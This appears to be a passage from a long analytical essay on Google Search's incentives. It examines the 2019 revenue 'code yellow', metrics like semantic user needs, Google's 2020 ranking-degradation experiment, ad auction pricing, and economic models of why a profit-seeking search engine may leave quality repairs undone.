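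### What the separation of search and ads allowed

At the trial, Gomes told the government's lawyer that Google did not generally try to keep the search side of the business separate from the ads side. He said the rule was that advertisers could not influence the ranking of organic results, however much they spent. Otherwise, the two teams were "working on the same page" and making one product, which had to look coherent to users. He recalled that Google had raised the maximum number of ads above the results from three to four, a decision he knew about but didn't make.

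Dischler gave a similar account in testimony that Google later sent to Search Engine Roundtable, a trade publication. He said the "church and state separation" meant that the organic team took no data from the ads team to affect its ranking or results.

This rule deals with the kind of corruption that Brin and Page associated with OpenText, in which an advertiser buys a place in the results, but it doesn't prevent the two teams from sharing goals. Google's April presentation affirms the separation, "esp ranking", and then describes an objective owned jointly by Gomes, Raghavan and Hiroshi Lockheimer, an executive whom Sabharwal had copied in to defend Chrome's position. Under this objective, Google would build more than three new search features for people looking to buy something or find a service, and increase "commercial visits" by a set amount.

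New search features could take clicks away from advertisements before the ads team had anything to replace them, as had happened with job listings. A joint effort called Project Mercury was meant to address this by having search and ads staff cooperate from the start, so that suitable advertisements were ready sooner. Dischler testified that the search team's role was only to tell the ads team what it was building. The speaker's notes in the presentation describe a somewhat larger role that included consulting on "commercial viability" and "aligning signals" between the two teams. The phrase about signals is too vague to show that advertising data reached the ranking formula, but it is hard to reconcile with a complete separation of search and ads.

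One guiding principle in the presentation was that revenue should be "a motivator, not a decider". This presumably means that the prospect of revenue can lead Google to start a project, but the project goes ahead only if it is good for users. The principle protects users from bad launches, but it does less to get repairs started when they have no prospect of revenue.

### From queries to needs

The two sides eventually agreed on a better measure. Gizmodo reported that Gomes and Raghavan settled on it in a meeting, though in court Gomes wasn't sure whether it came from a meeting or some other process. They wanted a number that would show growth without rewarding Google for making people search again.

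A semantic user need (SUN) is a group of queries with similar meanings that someone makes in a single visit. In the lawyer's example in court, a person who searches for "costume" and then "Halloween costume" has made two queries but has one need. If they then search for a restaurant in Washington, that is a second need. Gomes said that improvements to search should increase the number of needs even if the number of queries goes down.

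SUNs remove the most obvious perverse incentive. People who have to retype a word, or search again because of a fault like the Bing bug, add to the query count but should add little or nothing to the count of needs.

But a need counts whether or not Google meets it, so someone who gives up after two searches adds one to the total, just like someone who finds the answer at once. The count also depends on how well the software recognises related queries. A person who searches for "headache after gym" and then for "signs of dehydration" may still be trying to answer the first question, and if the software counts a second need, the failed search raises the metric. Google could also raise the number by prompting people to search for more things, whether or not they benefit, and Gomes's earlier worry about excessive notifications would apply there too. He told the court that SUNs measured how useful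 Google was for a variety of needs, and didn't quite measure users' experience.

Google still corrected its own metric. Its staff saw the flaw before the trial made it public, and they replaced the metric with one that is harder to raise by accident. It helped that the search and ads teams needed a goal they could both accept, and that the head of Search wouldn't accept queries as that goal.

Correcting the metric may also have cost Google little revenue. The lawyer, referring to an internal presentation, asked Gomes whether needs with one or two queries accounted for 78% of Google's revenue. Gomes didn't know. If the figure is right, needs that took three or more queries brought in only 22%, so Google didn't have much revenue at stake in long strings of repeated searches. Google still uses the old metric in some places, and its executives quote query growth to investors as a sign that AI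 Overviews are working.

### Did Google weaken its ranking to raise revenue?

The emails show that the finance and ads teams pressed the search team for higher targets, that growth projects took up much of the search team's staff, and that ads leaders wanted the Chrome team to withdraw an improvement. They contain no instruction to change how web pages are ranked or to relax a defence against spam. Some commentators have claimed more than the emails show.

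In October 2023, during the trial, Wired published an opinion article by Megan Gray, a lawyer who had worked for DuckDuckGo, a rival search engine. Gray claimed, based on a slide she had seen in the courtroom, that Google secretly rewrote people's queries to make them more commercial, for example by adding a clothing brand. Google replied that the slide was about matching advertisers' keywords to queries, which affects ads, not organic results. Wired withdrew the article within days, saying the piece didn't meet the magazine's editorial standards.

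Readers can easily make this sort of mistake with the exhibits because the teams use the same words for different things. When Dischler asked about "ranking tweaks" in May 2019, he almost certainly meant the order of suggestions in Chrome's address bar, which Sabharwal had been calling "search ranking". The "rollback" in the same thread was a reversal of Chrome's change and did not affect the ranking of web pages.

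The best-known account of the code yellow is Ed Zitron's, from April 2024. Zitron casts Gomes as a hero whom Raghavan pushed out in order to run Search for profit. He argues that Google responded to the code yellow by undoing earlier improvements to its ranking. Google released a large update to its ranking systems in March 2019, shortly before the emergency ended, and traffic rose at some sites that earlier updates, including anti-spam updates, had demoted. Zitron acknowledges that he is guessing about the connection between the March update and the code yellow.

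Google called the claim "baseless speculation" in a statement to Search Engine Roundtable. It said that the update was designed to improve results and had not weakened its protections against spam, but it gave no data. Zitron's second article, *In Response To Google*, cited an analysis by Sistrix, an SEO software company, which found that 75% of the sites that gained from the March update had lost rankings in the 2018 updates.

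This figure is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose, using invented totals, that 1,000 sites lost rankings in 2018 and 100 sites gained in March 2019, 75 of them from the earlier group. Then 75% of the winners were earlier losers, but 92.5% of the earlier losers did not recover. Some overlap is likely anyway, since sites that depend heavily on whatever these updates adjust will tend to move each time. Google may also have been restoring some good sites it had demoted by mistake, which would be an ordinary repair. Specialists who studied the update at the time were also cautious. Schwartz (2019), in *Barry Schwartz's Articles*, wrote in a headline that the update contained many reversals but was not a reversal.

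The timing of the March 2019 update is also weak evidence that a revenue emergency prompted it. GSQi's *The March 12, 2019 Google Core Algorithm Update* reports that Google had released three similar updates in 2018, in March, August and late September, and that people in the SEO industry had been waiting for the next one since the autumn.

The emails are slight evidence against Zitron's theory. About ten days after the update, Raghavan complained that nobody had done anything to mitigate the weakness in queries. The next day, Gomes told two senior colleagues in Search that turning off ranking improvements was among the things that made him deeply uncomfortable, which would have been strange if they had all just done it. The theory could still be true, since Google could have tried to raise queries and failed, but so far no document supports it.

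The emails don't fit Zitron's portrayal of Gomes as the hero and Raghavan as the villain very well either. Zitron calls Raghavan the "true mastermind" of the code yellow, but Dischler and Venkataraman signed the announcement, and Raghavan was one of its recipients. They worked in his department, so he may still have been behind it. Zitron does not mention that Raghavan had warned finance about the damage that revenue targets were doing. Gomes wrote in February that small tweaks to raise engagement had not appealed to him in the past but might be useful. He left Search in 2020 and Raghavan took over, but the exhibits don't show why.

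Zitron is more convincing when he objects to Google's broader defence that its ads systems do not affect the organic results. He replied that this leaves out the influence of the advertising and finance departments on the people who run Search, and the emails about targets support him.

Zitron's best example is the May 2019 redesign of Google's mobile search, which replaced the bright green label on advertisements with a small black "ad" and otherwise made the link look the same as an organic result. Zitron guessed that this helped Google to meet its revenue targets. He quotes other parts of Dischler's email of 3 May, but not the passage that supports this guess, in which Dischler told his colleagues that the search team was helping ads to speed up the launch of "a new mobile layout" by the end of May, and that it would be "very revenue positive". If this was the same redesign, as the date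 suggests, then the search team helped to rush out a change that made advertisements harder to recognise while the company was short of revenue. The separation of search and ads did not prevent this, because the organic results could stay where they were.

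## How much revenue does a search engine lose when its results get worse?

Whether Gomes's response to weak queries made commercial sense depends on how many people stop coming back when results get worse, and how soon. Google ran an experiment that measured this in 2020, the year after the code yellow.

### Google's degradation experiment

For about three months, Google weakened some large components of its ranking system, including Navboost, which relies on past clicks, and Synonyms, which handles different words for the same thing. This lowered the raters' IS score by 1 point, about twice as much as dropping Wikipedia would. The US District Court for the District of Columbia put the accompanying fall in global search revenue at 0.66% to 0.99%.

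Alphabet reported about $104.1 billion of revenue from "Google Search & other" in 2020. Over a full year, the loss would therefore be between

$104.1 billion × 0.0066 ≈ $0.69 billion

and

$104.1 billion × 0.0099 ≈ $1.03 billion

These figures are slightly too high because the category includes revenue from Gmail, Maps and Google's app store. By 2022 the category had grown to more than $162 billion, and the same percentages would equal $1.07 billion to $1.60 billion.

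If an engineer costs $500,000 a year (an invented figure), Google could employ about 1,400 to 2,000 engineers to recover the lost point and break even. Revenue fell when quality fell, so even a company that cared only about revenue would have a reason to repair its ranking.

But Google could raise revenue more easily by changing its ad auctions. Randomly swapping the leading bidders' scores raised revenue by 5.74%, six to nine times the loss from a one-point drop in IS, although the two percentages may not be shares of the same total. An executive who had one spare team and considered only revenue would assign it to another auction change.

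Revenue is also a poor guide to individual repairs, because a single repair rarely raises IS by a whole point. If a repair raised IS by a hundredth of a point and revenue rose in proportion, it would bring in $7 million to $10 million a year. That is at most about 0.01% of search revenue, and an ordinary experiment would be unlikely to detect it. A company could use revenue to decide how much to spend on search quality overall, but it would still need a metric like IS to decide which ranking changes to keep.

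Nayak warned the court against extending the result to larger losses. He said the relationship might not stay linear and there might be "inflection points" beyond which Google would lose much more traffic. This seems plausible, since people may put up with slightly worse results for years and then leave once they have a reason to try something else. If so, a company whose results got worse by a tenth of a point at a time would lose little revenue at first and could not predict the later losses from the early ones.

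### What a three-month test can miss

Most companies that run online experiments have to guess the long-run effect of a change from a short test. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects what 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities knew about this problem. The experts largely agreed that a change that looks good in the short run is seldom bad in the long run. At Netflix, for example, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of 200 experiments.

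Changes to the quality of content can have opposite effects in the short and long term. When Bing deliberately made its results less relevant, people at first put more effort into rewording their queries, but gradually lost confidence and came back less often. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy", watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group. Facebook removed some quality rules for a random group of users, who were more active than other users after a month but less active after two years.

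Google's experiment had already found a loss within about three months, so the main doubt is about its size. Suppose that a loss approaches its final level L along an exponential curve, covering half of the remaining distance every h months. After t months it will have reached

loss(t) = L × (1 − 2^(−t/h))

The experts told Sigerson and colleagues that when social media companies change how they rank content, the half-life h for the effect on daily users is around one month. With that half-life, a three-month test would capture 87.5% of the final loss, and Google's revenue would eventually fall by 0.75% to 1.13%. With a half-life of six months, the test would capture only 29%, and the final loss would be 2.3% to 3.4%. Habits formed over many years may well take longer to change than habits on social media. In an experiment at the music service Pandora, changing the number of advertisements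 could have more than twice as large an effect after a year as after two months.

An experiment on some of Google's users also leaves out what would happen if everyone's results became worse. Newspapers would write about it, and people would recommend other search engines to their friends. Rivals would gain users, and with them more data and money to improve their own results. These effects would all add to the loss, and could partly explain why Nayak expected a large decline in quality to cost more than the experiment implied.

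### Do people leave when results get worse?

The best evidence from outside Google comes from a field experiment that economists first reported in 2025. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) recruited desktop computer users in the United States and recorded their searches with a browser extension. About 96% of the final sample of 1,461 people normally used Google.

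The economists asked one group of Google users which search engine they wanted and showed them how to switch, but Bing's share of their searches rose from 0.7% to only 1.9%. They offered another group $10 to use Bing for two weeks, and 58% did. When the economists stopped paying and asked this group to choose again, 33% of those who had switched kept Bing. In a later survey of people who had kept Bing, 66% said it was better than they had expected.

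For half of the Google users who were offered $10, the extension also reversed the order of the organic results on every Bing page, so that the best result came last. This was a much cruder way to worsen results than the one Google used in its own experiment. The share of Bing pages on which people clicked the top organic result fell from about 24% to 8%, and people who saw the reversed order rated Bing's quality lower. Yet when they were free to choose their search engine, Bing's share of their searches was only 3.4 percentage points lower than among people who saw the normal order.

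The standard error was 2.9 points, so the true effect could be zero or as much as 9 points. Even a loss of 3.4 points would matter to Bing, because only about a third of the people who tried the normal version stayed with it, and Bing would lose about one in ten of those who stayed. The result therefore doesn't show that people don't care about the order of results, but it is striking that such a severe change had no clear effect on which search engine they used.

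Allcott and colleagues found that the reversed results also roughly doubled ad clicks, from about 1.7 per hundred result pages to about 3.6. Brin and Page had expected something like this in 1998, when they argued that better results reduce the need for advertisements. If Google's milder degradation had a similar effect, the fall of 0.66% to 0.99% is a net figure. Google would have lost more than this from people who searched less, and recovered some of it from people who clicked on an ad because the organic results were unhelpful.

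Inattention seems to be one reason people stay with a search engine. The economists paid a separate group $10 to make Bing their default for two days, and nearly half of those who accepted were still using it two months later. When the economists asked some of them why, 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or found it too much effort, while 38% said they preferred Bing. From patterns like these, the economists estimated that 34% of users never reconsider their search engine.

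Google users also have a low opinion of Bing, which they haven't tried. The economists noticed that reversing the order of Bing's results made them about as irrelevant as Google users had expected Bing's normal results to be. Google's results would have to become worse than what these users expect from Bing before many of them would consider leaving.

The participants regularly take surveys for money and may be more willing than most people to change search engines for $10. The experiment also left out phones, where switching may be harder. Three of the economists used to work at Microsoft Research, one has consulted for Google, and Bing supplied some of the data.

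### The court's inference about monopoly power

The court used Google's 2020 experiment as evidence that Google was a monopolist. In its findings of fact, it concluded that a significant fall in quality would not cause a significant loss of revenue. Later in the opinion it went further, writing that Google "would not lose search revenue", which is not what the experiment found. The court treated Google's freedom to lower quality like the freedom to raise prices. It also cited Google's admission that it doesn't consider whether users will go to any specific rival when it changes Search.

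One objection is that the experiment measured revenue, not profit. A monopolist makes more money by raising its prices, but Google made less by weakening its ranking, and nothing in the court's account suggests that it saved enough on computing or staff to make up the difference. A law review article that the court cited describes a seller that gains from lower quality, either because it cuts costs or because the seller's interests conflict with its customers'. The experiment shows that lower quality would cost Google little, but it would take further evidence to show that Google would profit from it.

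It is also unclear how much revenue a search engine without monopoly power would have lost. Bing has only about 6% of US queries, but Allcott and colleagues couldn't detect a loss of users when they reversed the order of its results. Perhaps most people are bad at judging search results or don't care much about them, and any search engine could decline by 1 IS point without losing much revenue.

One reasonable reply is that inattention and ignorance of rivals are themselves sources of market power. Google's default contracts help preserve both, because people who never leave the preset search engine don't learn what the others are like. On this view, the court was right about Google's power, even if the experiment alone couldn't establish it. The experiment was in any case a small part of the court's reasoning.

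The legal question matters less to the correction loop than how much revenue Google loses when its results get worse. Whether users stay because of Google's contracts or because they barely notice the difference, too few leave to put more than modest pressure on Google to fix its ranking.

### Why Google cut the number of ads on phones

Google has responded to long-run losses in its advertising business. People who see poor ads can learn to ignore ads in general, which Google's researchers call ads blindness. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) explained in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* how they measured it while working in Google's search advertising group.

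It is hard to separate what people have learned from their immediate reaction to a different page. If Google shows one group more advertisements than another, the two groups' click counts will differ from the first day. The counts will then drift as people learn, but the drift is small, and holidays or changes to the system can easily hide it.

One solution is to run the experiment for several months and then show both groups the same page. Any remaining difference in how often the groups click must come from what they saw earlier. This works well, but the researchers get no results until the experiment is over.

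To track the learning each day, the researchers added a second group, which they chose afresh daily from people who normally saw the ordinary page. They selected people by cookie, a small file that identifies a browser rather than a person. On any given day, both groups saw the same number of ads, but only the long-term group had been seeing that many for weeks, so the difference between their click rates was a daily measure of ad blindness.

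Suppose that extra advertisements raise revenue by 15% at first. The newcomers click on 10 advertisements per hundred pages, and the long-term group, seeing the same pages, clicks on 9. Learning has cut clicks by 10%, so the gain in revenue has shrunk to 3.5% (1.15 × 0.90 = 1.035). If blindness later cuts clicks by 15%, revenue will be about 2% lower than it was before Google added the advertisements (1.15 × 0.85 ≈ 0.98). (The numbers are invented.)

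Hohnhold and colleagues followed ten changes to the number or ranking of advertisements in this way. In each case, people's willingness to click approached a new level along a roughly exponential curve. The full paper, *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015), found that their willingness changed because of the quality of the advertisements they had already seen or clicked on, including the pages those advertisements led to. Good advertisements made people more willing to click in future.

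The learned effects were strong on smartphones, and Google cut the number of ads in its mobile search results by about half over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report that the cut was good for both users and the business. They concluded that "more ads equals more money" may hold in a short experiment but is misguided in the long run.

This is the clearest case so far of Google making a change for users that a short-term revenue test would have rejected. The account comes from Google's own staff, who were reporting a success, but the decision was real and affected a large source of income. To make that decision, Google had to invent a new kind of experiment. A typical study took about three months, so even Google had few data points.

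Google may find it harder to learn the same lesson about organic results. Google sells clicks on advertisements, and while bad advertisements reduce those clicks, bad organic results can increase them, as happened when Allcott and colleagues reversed Bing's rankings. Revenue may therefore rise at first and fall only when people search less.

Google's restraint on phones may not have lasted. In February 2019, Fox mentioned two and a half screens of mobile advertisements. The advertisements may have been larger as well as more numerous, but either change makes users scroll further to reach the first organic result.

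### How long-term value enters the auction

Google also built the long-term effect into its auctions. In 2011 it changed the formula that decides which advertisements appear, and in what order, to take account of how showing an advertisement would affect people's later behaviour. The US District Court for the District of Columbia gives the formula as

LTV = bid × pCTR − β

LTV, the score that decides the auction, is the long-term value of showing the advertisement. The bid is the most the advertiser will pay per click, and pCTR is the predicted click-through rate. The last term, β, stands for blindness and is an estimate of how much showing this advertisement will reduce engagement with future advertisements.

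Suppose that two shoe shops want the top position:

| | Bid | pCTR | β | LTV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop A | $4.00 | 0.10 | $0.05 | $0.35 |
| Shop B | $3.00 | 0.08 | $0.04 | $0.20 |

Shop A wins. In a simplified version of Google's auction, it pays the lowest price per click that would still match Shop B's score. That price is $2.50, because 2.50 × 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.20. If Shop A's ad were misleading and had a β of $0.25, its LTV would fall to $0.15 and Shop B would win, even though Shop A would probably have brought in more money that day.

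Google used the β term to correct its own proxy for an advertisement's value. The term protects people from ads that would make them less likely to click on other ads. It counts other harms, such as pushing a useful organic result off the screen, only if they also make people less likely to click on ads later.

### Raising prices without touching the ranking

Google can also change the auction to raise the price of a click. The court described three ways in which it did so.

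The first, squashing, raises the runner-up's predicted click-through rate above Google's real estimate. If Google raises Shop B's rate from 0.08 to 0.10, Shop B's LTV becomes $0.26. Shop A still wins, but its price per click rises 24%, from $2.50 to $3.10, even though neither advertisement has changed and the user sees the same page. Dischler testified that the main purpose of squashing was to give smaller advertisers a chance, but the court found that Google's records did not support this. About 95% of queries showed the same advertisements after the change, and Google judged success by whether squashing raised revenue.

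With format pricing, Google charges for extra text and links in an advertisement, such as a link to a shop's opening hours, which it originally added for free. In 2017 it sharply raised the price for 15% of advertisers for six weeks to see whether they would drop the extras or spend less. It found no notable sign that advertisers gave up the extras, and half of the initial revenue gain lasted. Format pricing eventually made up about 20% of what Google earned from text advertisements per thousand queries.

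The randomised auction, which occasionally swapped the top two bidders, replaced format pricing in 2019 because it raised even more revenue. In February 2020, Shop A would have needed to lead by a factor of about 3.7 to be sure of first place, and advertisers could not opt out.

Google introduced these increases gradually so that they would look like ordinary fluctuations. In its own research, 85% of the explanations advertisers gave for price changes were about themselves, their competitors or the season, not Google. Google worried that prices might rise high enough to drive advertisers away, so it ran experiments to stay below that point. Like the research on ads blindness, these experiments looked beyond the first few weeks, but they measured how much advertisers would tolerate.

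These methods helped Google meet its targets. It aimed to increase revenue by about 20% a year, and a company chart shows growth of between about 20% and 22% in eight of the nine years to 2018. The court found that if Google seemed likely to miss a target, it could declare a code yellow and make launches that raised prices a top priority. Raghavan's "heroic RPM engineering" in early 2019 was probably an example of this.

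This helps the engineers who rank web pages, because Google can fill a gap in its revenue without asking them for more queries or making any organic result worse. But it also makes a decline in search quality harder to spot in the accounts. In Google's three-month experiment, losing a whole IS point would have reduced growth by no more than about one percentage point, the difference between 21% and 20% growth in a year.

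## Which repairs does a profit-seeking search engine leave undone?

Google loses revenue when its results get worse, so it has a financial reason to repair them. But a repair can also cost revenue directly, for example by giving people a free link to something they would otherwise have reached through an advertisement. A company that cared only about revenue would leave undone any repair that lost more revenue than it brought in.

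### A rule for choosing repairs

Suppose that a repair raises quality by q points on the IS scale, and that each extra point increases search revenue by s percent because people search more. The repair also changes revenue by r percent in other ways, such as by moving clicks from advertisements to organic results. A corrector that cares only about revenue will ship the repair when

s × q + r > 0

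Google's 2020 experiment suggests that s is between 0.66 and 0.99. The table applies the rule to three repairs. (The repairs and their values of q and r are invented.)

| Repair | q | s × q | r | Change in revenue | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move copied articles down | 0.05 | 0.033% to 0.050% | 0 | +0.033% to +0.050% | Ship |
| Put product manuals above shops | 0.05 | 0.033% to 0.050% | −0.020% | +0.013% to +0.030% | Ship |
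| Put official websites first | 0.10 | 0.066% to 0.099% | −0.150% | −0.084% to −0.051% | Block |

Putting official websites first would help users most, but it is the only repair the company blocks. As Brin and Page noticed, an airline has less need to buy ads on searches for its own name if its website already comes first. At Google's 2020 revenue, this repair would cost the company $53 million to $87 million a year.

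Few companies are this single-minded. If a company also values quality for its own sake, and would give up w percent of its revenue for one more point, it will ship a repair when

(s + w) × q + r > 0

Putting official websites first costs 1.5% of revenue per point of quality. The company would ship this repair only if w were more than 0.51 when s is 0.99, or more than 0.84 when s is 0.66. In 2020, it would have had to give up $530 million to $870 million a year for each point. A company with a larger w ships more repairs, but it still skips any that cost more than s + w per point.

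By the same rule, if official websites already came first, a company that cared only about revenue would move them down, because doing so would raise revenue. In practice, a company may hesitate to create a fault that it would leave alone if it already existed. To create one, an engineer has to propose the change and colleagues may object, whereas an existing fault stays if nobody does anything.

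Faults of this kind can therefore build up. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 new faults appear each year, that each lowers quality by 0.01 points, and that 10 of them would cost more to fix than the company would earn back. After ten years the company has fixed 900 faults and left 100, which together lower quality by one point. Outsiders would see a company that fixes 90% of its faults each year. The correction loop would be working, but the only faults left would be those the company would lose money by fixing.

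Google's decisions differ from this rule because its ranking engineers reportedly don't see advertising revenue, so they can't reject a repair for having a negative r. Their managers could still apply something like the rule when deciding which teams to expand. The value of s is uncertain, and may be higher than the experiment implies because Google measured a net loss. Under the rule, a higher s would allow more repairs.

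### Why better results can cost money

The table assumes that better results can reduce revenue even if they cost nothing to produce. Economists have found several ways this can happen in models of a profit-maximising search engine with no competitors.

In *Search Engines*, White (2013) assumes that some merchants pay to advertise while others appear among the organic results for free. Better organic results make searching easier, which attracts users, but they also bring in more merchants who don't pay. The extra competition lowers the prices advertisers can charge their customers, and therefore how much they will pay the search engine.

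White works through a case in which quality costs nothing to produce. A number γ, between 0 and 1, measures how much better organic results reduce the effort of searching. The most profitable outcome for the search engine is one in which

- the product sells for (1 − γ)/4, where 1 is the most that any user would pay for it
- (3 + γ)/(1 − γ) merchants sell it
- a share γ/(1 + γ) of those merchants appear for free.

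If γ is close to 0, there are three merchants, nearly all of them paying, and the price is about 0.25. If γ is 0.5, there are seven merchants, a third of whom appear for free (White allows fractions of a merchant), and the price is 0.125. So even a monopolist provides good organic results if they matter enough to users, but it stops improving them while users would still benefit from further improvement. In the first version of the paper, White (2008) concluded that a search engine has a reason to hold back quality "even when it would be technically costless" to provide it.

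White also finds that the search engine values an improvement by its worth to people on the verge of not searching, because their decisions might change, while the benefit to society depends on its worth to everyone who searches. White suggests that the people on the verge are often novices. A repair that mainly helps experts, who would search anyway, could therefore have an s close to zero, even if they value it highly. The same incentive can lead a company to spend too much on features that novices like.

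A company can also lose money by helping people find things too quickly. *Why Do Intermediaries Divert Search?* (Hagiu and Jullien, 2007) models this for shopping malls and magazines as well as websites. Each user prefers one of two stores but doesn't know which. The intermediary knows, and chooses how often to send people to their preferred store first. People who go to the other store first may spend money there before they make a second trip.

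Suppose that 1,000 people could use the intermediary. A visit to their favourite store is worth $8 to them, and a visit to the other store is worth $2. Each visit also costs them time and effort worth between $0 and $10, spread evenly across the 1,000 people. The intermediary earns $1 when someone visits their favourite store and $3 when they visit the other one. (The numbers are invented.)

If the intermediary always sends people to their favourite store first, 800 people use it, and 200 of them find visits cheap enough to go on to the other store as well. It earns 800 × $1 + 200 × $3 = $1,400. If it sends people to a random store, they need 1.5 visits on average to get $9 of value, so anyone whose visits cost more than $6 each gives up, leaving 600 people. All of them eventually reach their favourite store and 400 visit the other one, so the intermediary earns 600 × $1 + 400 × $3 = $1,800,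 which is 29% more revenue from a quarter fewer users.

If the favourite store paid $3 and the other store $1, accurate directions would earn $2,600 and random ones $2,200. The result depends on where the money comes from, and a search engine earns nothing when people click on an organic result. It also depends on how many people are close to giving up, because those are the users a company loses by wasting their time.

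### Advertising on other websites

A search engine may compete for advertising with the websites it sends people to. *Integration and Search Engine Bias* (de Cornière and Taylor, 2014) models a search engine that directs each user to one of two websites, where all three sell advertisements. Advertisers can reach the same person on the search page or on the website, so more advertisements on the websites lower the price of the search engine's own.

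Suppose that one website shows 2 advertisements and the other shows 4, and that the search engine can charge $10 minus the average number that its users go on to see. Users dislike advertisements, so they are best off if more of them, say 60%, go to the website with fewer. The average is then 2.8 and the search engine charges $7.20. If it sends 70% there instead, it can charge $7.40. (These numbers are invented too.)

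A small shift away from the split of users between two websites that is best for users hardly affects them, because the people redirected like both websites almost equally. The search engine loses almost no traffic, but its advertising prices start to rise immediately. Some bias is therefore profitable even if the company owns neither website. The bias disappears if the two websites are alike, or if advertisers don't treat them as alternatives to the search page.

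If the search engine buys one of the websites, it has a reason to send more people there. But it also earns more from each user, which gives it a stronger reason to attract users with good results. It will also show fewer advertisements on its own website, which users like, in order to keep advertising prices up. De Cornière and Taylor therefore find that ownership can increase or reduce bias. If the two websites offer the same content, users can gain from the purchase even though the rival website loses all its traffic.

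*In Google We Trust?* (Burguet, Caminal and Ellman, 2013) describes a second incentive for a search engine to distort its results. In the model, people buy products through advertisements on the search page or on the websites they read, and they are less attentive to advertisements on pages that don't interest them. By sending people to pages that match their interests slightly less well, the search engine makes the websites' advertisements less effective and sells more products through its own. It can also give its best advertising position to a merchant with a high profit margin instead of the one users would prefer.

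If the search engine distorts anything, it starts with whatever harms users least per dollar it gains. Suppose that a wrong page costs the user $1 and earns the search engine $0.50, while a worse advertisement costs the user $3 and earns it $2. The wrong page does $2 of harm per dollar gained and the worse advertisement does $1.50, so the search engine distorts its advertisements. If websites then get better at matching advertisements to their readers, weakening those websites with a wrong page might earn the search engine $0.80 instead of $0.50. The harm from a wrong page would fall to $1.25 per dollar gained, so the improvement in the websites' technology would lead the search engine to make its organic ranking worse instead of its advertisements.

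Burguet and colleagues also studied search engines that sell advertisements on behalf of other websites. If a search engine does this for every website, and the websites are similar, it no longer gains by making their advertisements less effective, and its results improve. If it does this for only some of them, it has more reason to steer people away from the rest, and users can end up worse off than if it did this for none.

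These models reduce a search engine to two or three choices, and none of them estimates how biased real rankings are. But they show that r can be negative for many kinds of improvement, not only when an advertiser asks for a favour.

### When restraint pays for itself

A fault that raises revenue today can reduce it later. Linden, Meek and Chickering (2009), in *The Pollution Effect*, simulated auctions to find out how this affects the way a search engine should rank its advertisements. They scored each advertisement by

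bid × CTR^α

where CTR is the chance that someone clicks on it. If α is 0, only the bid matters. If α is 1, as it was at most search engines at the time, the bid and the chance of a click count equally. Higher values of α favour relevant advertisements even more.

Linden and colleagues ran 9.6 million simulated auctions, with bids and click rates modelled on data from Yahoo. When they assumed that bad advertisements did no lasting harm, revenue was highest with α at 0. When they instead assumed that people who see irrelevant advertisements look at all advertisements less often, revenue was almost the same for any α between 0.3 and 2. The advertisements became steadily more relevant as α increased across that range, so the search engine could show users much better advertisements while losing almost no revenue.

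Revenue is so flat across this range that a company with even a tiny w would choose the high end, while one that cared only about revenue might settle anywhere in it. But the result depends on how much lasting harm the advertisements do, which Linden and colleagues assumed rather than measured. When they made the effect 20% weaker, revenue was highest with a lower α, between 0.2 and 0.5. When they made it 20% stronger, revenue was highest with α between 1 and 2, so restraint increased revenue.

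A company can't tell whether restraint will cost it money until it knows how much lasting harm its ads do. This may be why Google went to so much trouble to measure ads blindness.

### Repairs that nobody starts

Under the selection rule, somebody proposes each repair and the company accepts or rejects it. Many repairs are never proposed, because the people who could make them are busy with other work.

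Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied employers who want several things from a worker but can't measure all of them equally well. Their example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills in the tests and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and clear writing. Teachers might do this while working as hard as before, or harder.

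Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the rewards should be for other tasks that compete for the same person's time. The best contract may be a fixed salary, even if the employer can measure some of the work well. A fixed salary requires people who will do a reasonable job without a bonus, which is probably true of most engineers who choose to work on search quality.

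Google can count queries every day, but nobody can predict what a year of research will be worth. This may help explain why Gomes saw growth projects crowding out research in 2019, which could happen without anyone rejecting a repair.

Another solution is to divide the work. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend giving the most easily measured tasks to one person, with strong incentives, and the rest to someone else, with weaker ones. Google's separation of search and ads resembled this arrangement. The ads team had precise revenue targets, while the search team looked after a product whose value was harder to measure. A shared target for commercial queries would have put an easily measured task back into the search team's job, alongside the work the target didn't cover.

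Holmstrom and Milgrom also point out that an employer who can't reward a task can restrict the activities that compete with it. Keeping revenue figures away from ranking engineers may work this way, since people can't easily optimize for a number they never see. But someone above the ranking and ads teams still has to divide staff between them, and can measure the ads team's results much more easily.

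### Who corrects the corrector?

Engineers correct the ranking formula and answer to managers, who answer to executives, who answer to investors. Engineers look at IS scores, executives watch query growth, and investors watch profits. Each of these measures is a proxy that someone may need to correct.

In his Nobel Prize lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, the economist Leonid Hurwicz (2007) traced this old problem to the Roman poet Juvenal, who thought it was useless to put guards on an unfaithful wife because the guards were no more trustworthy than she was. Plato had been more hopeful, and held in *The Republic* that people should be able to trust a city's guardians and that it would be absurd for guardians to need guarding.

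In the selection rule, Plato's guardian is a corrector with a very large w. The regress ends with such a person if they have the final say. If they report to someone with a revenue target, their superior can overrule or replace them. For the same reason, adding a department to audit search quality does not end the regress if the department reports to the same executives.

The regress can also end with users. They want useful results for their own sake, so nobody has to give them a target, and they can punish a search engine by leaving. The models suggest that this works best when users have good alternatives, the company plans for the long term and the faults are easy to see.

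Good alternatives raise s because more people leave when results get worse. If competition doubled s to between 1.32 and 1.98, putting official websites first might become profitable, since it costs 1.5% of revenue per point. But Hagiu and Jullien warn that competition doesn't always help users. Intermediaries compete for users by being accurate when stores are available through all of them and each user picks one. If instead each store picks one intermediary and users try them all, intermediaries compete for stores and may become less accurate than a monopolist. Search engines seem closer to the first case, since most websites appear on all of them and most people stick to one.

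Charging users may also help. In a later paper, *Strategic Search Diversion, Product Affiliation, and Platform Competition*, Hagiu and Jullien find that access fees give platforms less reason to divert users.

A company's time horizon matters because users are slow to leave. If the loss from worse results has a half-life of six months, each point is eventually worth 2.3% to 3.4% of revenue. Putting official websites first would then raise revenue by 0.08% to 0.19%, but a company that relied on a three-month test would still block the change. An executive with a quarterly target might block it even after seeing the long-run estimate.

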